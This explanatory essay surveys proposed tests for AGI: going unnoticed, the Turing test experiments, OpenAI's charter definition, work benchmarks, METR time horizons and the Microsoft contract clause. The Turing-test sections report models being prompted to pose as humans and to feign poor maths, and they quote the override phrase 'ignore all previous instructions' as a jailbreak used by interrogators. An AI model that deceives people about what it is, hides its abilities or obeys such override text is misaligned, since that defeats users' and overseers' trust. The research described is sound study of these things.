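If 80 of 100 general systems and 70 of 100 narrow ones go unnoticed, then 80 of the 150 unnoticed systems are general. Learning that a system goes unnoticed therefore raises the observer's estimate that it is general from 50% to only about 53%, even though four out of five general systems pass the test.

With these numbers, the observer learns more when people notice the system. They notice 20 of the general systems and 30 of the narrow ones, so being noticed lowers the probability that a system is general from 50% to 40%. Most software is narrow, so a starting probability of 1% is more realistic, and going unnoticed would raise it to about 1.1%.

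Going unnoticed would have to be nine times as common among general systems as among narrow ones to raise the probability that a system is general from 50% to 90%. If 80% of general systems went unnoticed, fewer than 9% of narrow ones could. That is hard to believe, because narrow devices such as motors, thermostats and spell-checkers go unnoticed all the time.

The assumption that general systems go unnoticed more often than narrow ones may be wrong. In Pew's survey, chatbots were the technology people most often thought of first, while Gallup's respondents overlooked AI in their maps and weather forecasts. If 20% of general systems went unnoticed, against 70% of narrow ones, learning that a system had gone unnoticed would lower the probability that it was general from 50% to about 22%. The surveys cover only the early years of chatbots, so they can't establish the long-run figures, but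 they do show that an advocate of the test needs evidence that going unnoticed makes a system more likely to be general.

### Adoption and resistance to training

The strongest argument for the test is that it tracks adoption. People keep noticing a tool that makes frequent mistakes, because they have to check its results. When millions of people stop checking, the tool has usually worked well for them for years. Their experience is evidence about the tool in the same way that accident records are evidence about drivers who have passed their test.

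But people also stop checking because of habit, even when they shouldn't. Adoption depends on price and convenience as well as ability. A laboratory might build a highly general system and keep it for its own staff, and the public wouldn't notice it because they didn't have it. A tester would have to exclude everyone who doesn't use the technology, and in Pew's 2026 survey about half of American adults didn't use chatbots. Counting users, hours and completed tasks would measure adoption more directly. Those figures wouldn't establish generality either, but they would distinguish a product that everyone relies on from one that nobody has heard of.

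The test also seems hard to cheat, because nobody can train a model on what the public will have stopped noticing ten years from now. With a benchmark, developers can train a model on similar questions, and sometimes the questions themselves leak into the training data.

Companies can change what people notice without changing the model. A phone maker can remove the word "AI" from a menu, or advertise that AI adjusts the screen brightness. A designer can hide a model inside a word processor, or make it more noticeable by giving it a name and a face. A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines would keep reminding users of this, however capable the chatbots became. The invisibility test is harder to train for than a benchmark, but easier to influence through design, advertising and law.

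### Recognising AGI in retrospect

Some people in the field expect to date AGI only in hindsight. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that people would look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created. Information Age reports that he thought the answer would be "about this time" and might be that model. M.G. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

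Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, predicted in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI would blend into existing economic growth of about 2% a year. He had looked for the arrival of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and could not find it, because new technology spreads slowly and its effects average out.

Both remarks fit the idea that there may be no obvious moment when AGI arrives, but neither supports using "going unnoticed" as a test for it. Brockman was drawing attention to a product at a launch, under the name AGI. Karpathy already defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he thought it was about ten years away. He predicted that its effect on the economy would blend into existing growth. Steady growth of 2% would be poor evidence that such a system existed, because it would also be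 expected if AGI never arrived.

Looking back can improve a judgement. In December 2008, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced that one had begun a year earlier. By then it had fuller figures on jobs, income and production, and a published definition of a recession. A historian of AGI would also know more than people do now, such as how a model performed over years of use and which of its early successes depended on training data. But the historian would still have to decide what counts as AGI. One who cares about breadth might date it to the first chatbots, while another who cares about paid work might choose a date twenty years later, and more records wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

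Governments also need to act before the historians finish their work. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates in 2008 before the committee's announcement because it had monthly figures to rely on. Suppose a law requires safety inspections once AGI exists and uses the invisibility test to decide when that is. If people take ten years to stop noticing a new technology, inspections won't begin until it has been in use for ten years, and the harm the law was meant to prevent may already have happened.

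Forecasters have a similar difficulty, because a question about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 could not be settled in 2030 if the sign of its arrival appears only in 2040. A forecaster could instead ask when most users will stop calling chatbots AI. An annual poll could settle that question, but the forecast would be about habits of speech, which might change because of a better model, a new brand name or boredom with the old term.

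## The Turing test: judging a machine by conversation

The Turing test judges a machine by whether people can tell it apart from a human in a written conversation. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it five years before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering it from the way people normally use the words would amount to a Gallup poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced the question with a game in which a judge compares the machine with a person.

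### The imitation game

Turing's game begins with a man and a woman who sit out of sight of an interrogator. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, and exchanges typed messages with both to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when the players were a man and a woman.

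Turing's pass mark therefore has to come from an experiment. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine passes by fooling them equally often. Hardly anyone runs the game with the man and the woman. Most researchers put one person against one machine and test whether interrogators identify the person more than half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

Some people instead use a pass mark of 70%, which comes from a misreading. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about machines, separate from the criterion. In 2014 the organisers of a public contest treated it as the criterion and announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. The program posed as a 13-year-old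 Ukrainian boy. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may have made the judges more tolerant of its weak conversation.

Turing left most of the other details open, including how many games to play, how to choose the human players and whether to reward them for doing well. In a 1952 radio discussion he described another version, in which a jury of people who are not experts on machines questions a single contestant. He guessed that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, used conversations lasting 5 to 25 minutes. It never awarded its silver medal, which required a program to fool half the judges in a three-player game.

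### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with a simpler game in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games when it had its best-performing prompt (the written instructions a model receives before a conversation). Interrogators correctly identified human partners in only 66% of games.

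A test with a single partner is easier for the machine, because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. Jones and Bergen (2026, first released in 2025) went back to three players in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator typed to a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator saw only about four replies from each witness.

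The language models received one of two prompts. The short one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. With the short prompt, they chose the two models in 36% and 38% of games, respectively.

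Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were trying. Random guessing would have given ELIZA about half its games, but it won 23%. GPT-4o, an older language model that was given the short prompt, won 21%. Because every game had one human and one program, people won 77% of their games against ELIZA but only 27% against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

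A model passed if its score was not significantly below 50%. This rule makes passing easier in a small experiment, because a real difference is harder to detect with fewer games. Among the Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 with the short prompt won 42% of 76 games, which was close enough to 50% to pass. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above 50% in both groups, so its pass did not depend on this leniency.

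But a score of 73% is strange for a test of indistinguishability. Interrogators who couldn't tell the witnesses apart would have chosen the model half the time, so the interrogators in this study must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and that GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than the people did. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never do better than 50%, and that if it does, something is wrong with the experiment. They suspect that playing both roles confused the participants. Jones and Bergen's explanation seems at least as likely, because only the model was instructed to play a convincing character.

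### Longer conversations and other judges

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with conversations that always lasted 15 minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table shows how often interrogators chose each program as the human.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
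|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Both language models passed again. LLaMa and ELIZA scored lower than they had with Prolific participants in the short games, which is consistent with more time helping the interrogator. But the participants were different people, and interrogators who exchanged more messages in the longer experiment were no more accurate.

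Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got nearly the opposite result. They brought 185 people to the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and seated interrogators and contestants in separate rooms. Each person played once. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games and took about 14 minutes on average.

The researchers also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is statistically no different from guessing. By Turing's standard, GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. The result also suggests that 50% is a reasonable substitute for the pass mark he described, and that researchers lose little by skipping the man-woman game.

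Game length is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two teams' results. In the New Zealand games, duration had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. GPT-4-Turbo was already an old model and was prompted to answer "in formal language", while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. Their interrogators caught GPT-4o in about four-fifths of its five-minute games when it had no persona. Nobody has yet reported a game without a time limit that used a 2026 model and a good persona.

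The closest attempt was in Finland in May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail there, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal written language. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, judges compared written answers from a person and the model. At the end, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

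Although the games lasted a long time, judges asked only about five questions in each. There were also only 36 games. If judges could identify the human 60% of the time, an experiment of that size would usually fail to show that they did better than chance.

### What a pass leaves unsettled

The result of a Turing test depends on the judges as well as the machine. The Finnish judges were often confident about a misleading clue, colloquial Finnish. In 23 assessments they took it as a sign of a human writer. Only 2 of those assessments were correct, 15 were wrong because the model was the one writing colloquially, and the judges were undecided in the other 6. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that such a test partly measures what people know about AI. The same model could therefore pass now and fail later if judges learn not to trust colloquial language.

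Good judges don't necessarily test intelligence either. Jones and Bergen found that the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used "jailbreaks", commands such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override a model's prompt. These tricks expose a language model without testing how well it reasons.

The test is attractive in theory because interrogators can ask about anything, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Four replies of small talk cover very little of human intellectual ability, so a pass under these conditions is much weaker evidence of breadth than the rules of the game would suggest.

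A machine may even have to hide its abilities to pass the Turing test. Turing saw this in 1950. In his sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. An earlier prompt by Jones and Bergen, quoted by Temtsin and colleagues, told the model that it was "pretty bad at math". In the three-player games, not knowing something was among the more reliable signs that a witness was human. An AI that admits to being an AI, or answers too fast or too well, loses at once, so the rules themselves can produce false negatives when the test is used to verify AGI.

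In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Bergen added that the models could appear human, but perhaps could not work out for themselves what that would take. The researchers had to give them a character to play. Jones and Bergen don't think this invalidates the pass, since every program needs some instructions and ELIZA's behaviour also came from a person. The Finnish experiment weakens the objection further, because the model suggested its own character. Segersven and Henttonen described their study to the model and asked it for a prompt. It proposed a casual Finn aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. They added only a rule about the length of its answers.

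Judges may also be too generous. ELIZA mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, yet people in the 1960s attributed understanding to it. The tendency to see a mind in a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect. Many of the interrogators who chose ELIZA in the five-minute games, where it scored 23%, did so for a different reason. They were used to polite chatbots, and they said ELIZA had been sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI.

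The philosopher Ned Block made a more basic objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a fixed length. It could pass the test by looking up each reply, without working anything out. No such machine could exist in practice, because there are far too many possible conversations, but the example shows that good conversation and intelligence are different things in principle. Segersven and Henttonen reply that critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much a speaker must know to talk like a member of a community.

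### The case for a harder test

Rahimov and colleagues would keep the Turing test but make it more demanding. To show that the conditions matter, they tested the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways. In the simple test, a participant chatted only with the model for two minutes. In the enhanced test, the participant compared the model with a person for five minutes. Participants first had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and both people earned a bonus if the participant chose correctly. When the model was prompted to act human, participants recognised it in 18 of 41 simple tests (44%) and 22 of 31 enhanced ones (71%). Without that prompt, they recognised it in 68% of simple tests and 93% of enhanced ones.

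The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it can't show whether the money, the extra time or the direct comparison caused the different result. The model was also tiny by 2025 standards, but it still fooled nearly three in ten people in the harder version. Stronger models with a persona have since passed three-player tests of the same length and longer.

The team also proposes a wider test, lasting well over five minutes, in which judges would have experience of spotting language models and the human contestant might be an expert, such as a software engineer. Both contestants could use the internet and other AIs, and the judge could ask them to build a website or make a video. Jones and Bergen also suggest tests lasting hours, with experts in AI or psychology as interrogators and rewards for being right. Turing's plan used lay questioners and included none of this, but the changes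 are a fair response to machines that can now handle small talk.

I think passing such a test would be strong evidence of general ability. A judge with several days could teach both contestants an invented game, return to it the next morning with a changed rule, and then ask for help with a real contract. Developers couldn't train a model on these questions in advance. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because the machine has to pretend to be human however long the test lasts, and a more skilled judge is also better at spotting a machine by its speed or with a jailbreak.

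### Tests that keep the judge and change the task

Some newer tests still have a machine pretend to be a person, but add other media to text. In October 2026, according to Zhang Mengran's report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), the company Tavus said that 26 of 54 people who had a one-minute video call with its model Griffin-Lite took it for a real person. With the company's previous system, 2.4% did. Passing on video is harder than passing in text because face, voice and timing all have to be convincing. But one minute leaves little time for questions, and the figures come from the company that sells the technology.

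Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test that doesn't require a machine to pretend to be human. The machine must enter an ordinary American home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee maker, the coffee and a mug, add water and press the right buttons. Wozniak named no judge, but anyone present could check whether the machine had made coffee. One success is enough to pass, and there is no rule about how many homes to try or how long the machine may take. Robots have made coffee in demonstrations with the equipment laid out for them, but as of late 2026 there appears to have been no formal trial in unfamiliar homes.

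The coffee test would be easy to check, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could pass it by building a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and does nothing else, while a system that could run a research laboratory by email would fail because it has no arms. The test does cover physical skills, which most definitions of AGI have dropped.

In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" limited to work done on a computer. In Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the contestant is either a machine or a skilled professional, and has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. The contestant might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

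This removes the main fault of the imitation game, since a machine gains nothing by making mistakes or typing slowly. It also tests learning, because the contestant must learn the job during the test and the developer doesn't know in advance which job the judge will choose. No results from a full run appear to have been published as of late 2026.

Ng's threshold needs to be more precise before two judges could be expected to agree on whether a machine meets it. "As well as a skilled human" could refer to the number of calls answered, the callers' satisfaction or a supervisor's opinion, and skilled operators differ on all of these. Someone also has to decide how many jobs a general system must learn, and which ones, because a machine that learns to handle calls in three days may be unable to learn bookkeeping in three weeks.

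## The OpenAI definition: outperforming people at most valuable work

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This moves the test from conversation to paid work. Andrew Ng's test of remote work does the same and also provides a judge, which OpenAI's definition lacks.

Along with the definition, OpenAI made a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values and takes safety seriously if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that trigger would require forecasting whether a system will meet the definition, which is harder than checking whether one already does.

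Looser versions of the definition appeared almost at once. On 10 April 2018, The Next Web's report *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* summed up OpenAI's aim as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* similarly describes systems "generally smarter than humans". A machine that reasons better than any lawyer but needs a person to start it, check it and file the documents might fit that description and still not meet the charter's definition.

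### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do is older than OpenAI. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI.

Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample from an American list of job classifications. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. The job of housekeeping cleaner, also in the sample, alone covers more than Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

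Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things." But no single human does all of them, so Nilsson is comparing AI with the whole workforce, which is a much higher standard than any one person.

OpenAI's definition is stricter than Nilsson's because it requires a system to outperform people, while Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. It is looser because it requires only that machines do most of the work, while Nilsson wanted them to do all the jobs eventually. Nilsson also said where his jobs came from, so two testers could at least start from the same list, but OpenAI's charter has no list. Its wording covers roofing, which is economically valuable, although people who apply the definition often discuss only work done at a computer.

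### Interpreting the wording

"Highly autonomous" does not specify how much help a system may have. Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed, because people do useful mental work that the model could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Cotra attributes such failures partly to weak long-term memory and difficulty learning on the job, which both matter more the longer a system works alone.

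Running a business tests autonomy better than answering a question does, because early mistakes have later consequences. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

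"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Suppose a system drafts a contract in four minutes for two dollars, and one draft in twenty contains a serious error. A lawyer takes a day, charges $800 and makes such an error once in a hundred drafts. The system is faster and cheaper but less reliable, so someone has to decide how much an error costs, which depends on what the contract covers. The charter doesn't specify which people the system must outperform either, so a tester could choose anyone from a new hire to the best person in the field.

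"Economically valuable work" is hard to define because value changes. If "valuable" means whatever employers pay people to do this year, a task may stop counting once machines do it cheaply. Elaine Rich's definition of AI, as whatever people still do better at the moment, has the same problem. A tester could avoid it by using a fixed list of tasks, for instance one based on the jobs and wages of 2018, but the list would no longer match the current economy. People also do a great deal of useful work without pay, such as looking after their own children, and it is unclear from the definition whether that counts.

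### Tasks, jobs and wages

The word "most" normally means more than half, but the definition doesn't say half of what. In an invented example, a town has 100 workers in three occupations, and each job consists of ten tasks that take equal time.

| Job | Workers | Yearly pay | Tasks on which the system outperforms people | Pay attached to those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 40 | $60,000 | 10 of 10 | $2.40 million |
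| Nurse | 40 | $70,000 | 4 of 10 | $1.12 million |
| Surgeon | 20 | $200,000 | 3 of 10 | $1.20 million |

The system passes if we count tasks. The 100 workers perform 1,000 tasks between them, and the system is better at 400 of the bookkeepers' tasks, 160 of the nurses' and 60 of the surgeons', for a total of 620, or 62%.

The system does not meet the definition if we count whole jobs, because it outperforms people at only one of the three occupations, and that one employs 40% of the workers. It can replace a bookkeeper completely, but a hospital that used it as a nurse would still need someone to do the other six tasks.

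Weighting the tasks by wages gives a different answer again. The town pays $9.2 million a year in wages, and $4.72 million of that is for tasks the system does better. This is 51%, so the system narrowly passes. Now suppose the town starts using the system, and bookkeepers' pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 because they have to compete with it. The total wage bill drops to $8.6 million and the system's share to $4.12 million, or 48%. The system no longer counts as AGI, although it does exactly what it did before.

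OpenAI's definition allows all three methods, and each is reasonable for some purpose. An engineer choosing what to automate would count tasks, a worker worried about unemployment would count jobs, and an economist estimating the effect on national income would probably weight by wages.

### Scores on paid projects

No study has measured AI against the whole economy, but two benchmarks come fairly close to the charter's idea of valuable work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The projects come from fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

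The best agent in October 2025 managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months but was still below half. The standard is also lower than the charter's, because a result that only equals the freelancer's counts as a success.

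OpenAI released GDPval, the second benchmark, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering, in nine large sectors of the American economy. OpenAI chose occupations that have high total wages and consist mostly of knowledge work. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan. To score a model, other professionals compare its result with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

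When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. If GDPval represented valuable work and a tie were good enough, that score would have met the "most" in OpenAI's definition a year ago. But only two months before OpenAI reported it, the Remote Labor Index had put the best agent at 2.5%.

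The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A GDPval task comes with full instructions and usually ends in one document or presentation, which the model produces in a single attempt. A freelance project can take days and end in a set of working files, and one broken file may ruin the whole delivery. GDPval's full name refers to "economically valuable tasks", but the charter refers to "work", and a system can do many of the tasks in a job without being able to do the job, as in the example of the imaginary nurses.

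### METR's time horizons

METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter.

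METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by very slow attempts than an ordinary average. Each model attempts each task six times, inside software that gives it tools. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers then fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

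They can read off an 80% horizon from the same curve, and it is always shorter. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. An 80% chance means four successes for each failure, and the model reaches that ratio when t equals h ÷ 4^(1/k).

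Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and that k is 1. Halving the length of a task then doubles the ratio of successes to failures, from 1:1 at two hours to 2:1 (67% success) at one hour and 4:1 (80%) at 30 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. If k is 0.6, the success rate changes more slowly with task length, so the 80% horizon is only 12 minutes. With k equal to 1, the 99% horizon is a little over one minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

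In METR's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% score therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task. Length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, and a tester who wants 80% reliability has to move to shorter tasks, fewer of which the model always fails. An employer who could recognise in advance the tasks the model always fails might safely give it much longer tasks.

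The newest results are in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

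The measurements are too uncertain for a judge to declare AGI as soon as the horizon reaches 40 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the tasks, and METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours from that task set was unreliable. The task set used for the November figures has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

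The figures also depend on how researchers analyse the data. Correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In June, METR (2026) warned that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its methodological choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the data are a much better guide to how fast models are improving than to whether a model has crossed a given threshold.

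Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

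The choice of a 50% or 80% success rate is also somewhat arbitrary for the charter's definition. METR recorded how often people succeeded at its tasks, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR usually reports models' results at fixed success rates unrelated to the human ones. If people finish a kind of week-long task 40% of the time and a model finishes it 55% of the time, the model outperforms them, even though it misses the 80% mark.

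### Work outside the tests

All three measurements leave out physical work, including that of Nilsson's dishwashers and roofer's helpers. GDPval includes nurses but tests only what they produce on a computer, so a system could score 100% on all three tests without being able to turn a patient over in bed.

The tests also supply the goal, while many jobs involve working out what the goal should be. A client may ask for a new website when the real problem is that nobody answers the phone. In the Remote Labor Index, someone has already written the brief. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Its November update added some tasks that require judgement, including one that asked models to design an AI evaluation METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the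 results good enough to use. However, they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

METR's tasks also leave out the context that workers build up on the job. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same program for three years might need twenty minutes, because they remember why the code was written that way. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced worker for a day.

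Figures from inside AI companies suggest how much this matters. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate 80% horizons for real work at both companies. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

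The comparison is rough because Naam derived the longer estimates from a general capability score instead of METR's measurements of the same models. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and may keep the easy ones for themselves or save the hard ones for the AI. But even if Naam's ratios were five times too high, the gap would be large enough to change the verdict under a definition based on "work".

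Finally, none of the tests covers accountability. An accountant can lose a licence or face a lawsuit if the company accounts they sign are wrong, and part of the fee pays for that risk. A benchmark compares only the documents. In the San Francisco shop, the AI made the decisions, but people bore the loss. If "work" includes answering for the result, a system may not be able to outperform people at some jobs until the law changes, however good its documents are.

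### The definition in Microsoft's contract

A charter can leave AGI vaguely defined for years because nobody has to act on it, but a contract that depends on AGI may cost one side money on the day AGI arrives. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) collects the public statements that show how OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with this problem.

On 22 July 2019, OpenAI announced an investment by Microsoft and its intention to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Microsoft's rights therefore depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Until 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that it had, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025). After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The board had to judge whether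 the technology was AGI without a public test, and OpenAI stood to gain from the answer.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial criterion for AGI the year before. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Anyone judging whether OpenAI had met this criterion would have to examine business forecasts instead of intelligence.

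Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but the reported wording referred to an ability to earn them, and accountants can only audit profits that a company has already made. Whether a system could earn $100 billion depends on its price, its running costs, the competition and the number of years allowed. Meeting the criterion would also be poor evidence of generality. Apple makes roughly that much profit in a year, largely by selling phones. An AI that only chose advertisements might eventually reach the target, and a fully general system would not reach it if OpenAI gave it away.

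On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. This at least partly removed the conflict of interest. The panel would act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled the timing of any verification. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe a test.

The panel's decision would have had financial consequences for both OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so it would have gained from early verification. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Its rights to models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided. The agreement also let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, but limited the computing power of such models until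 OpenAI declared AGI. Engineers can check a limit on computing power from records, but the panel would have had to decide what AGI meant before it could verify it.

On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. The panel's job had not changed either. The companies had not published the definition, so outsiders could not apply it or check that it was the same.

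Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term AGI no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement.

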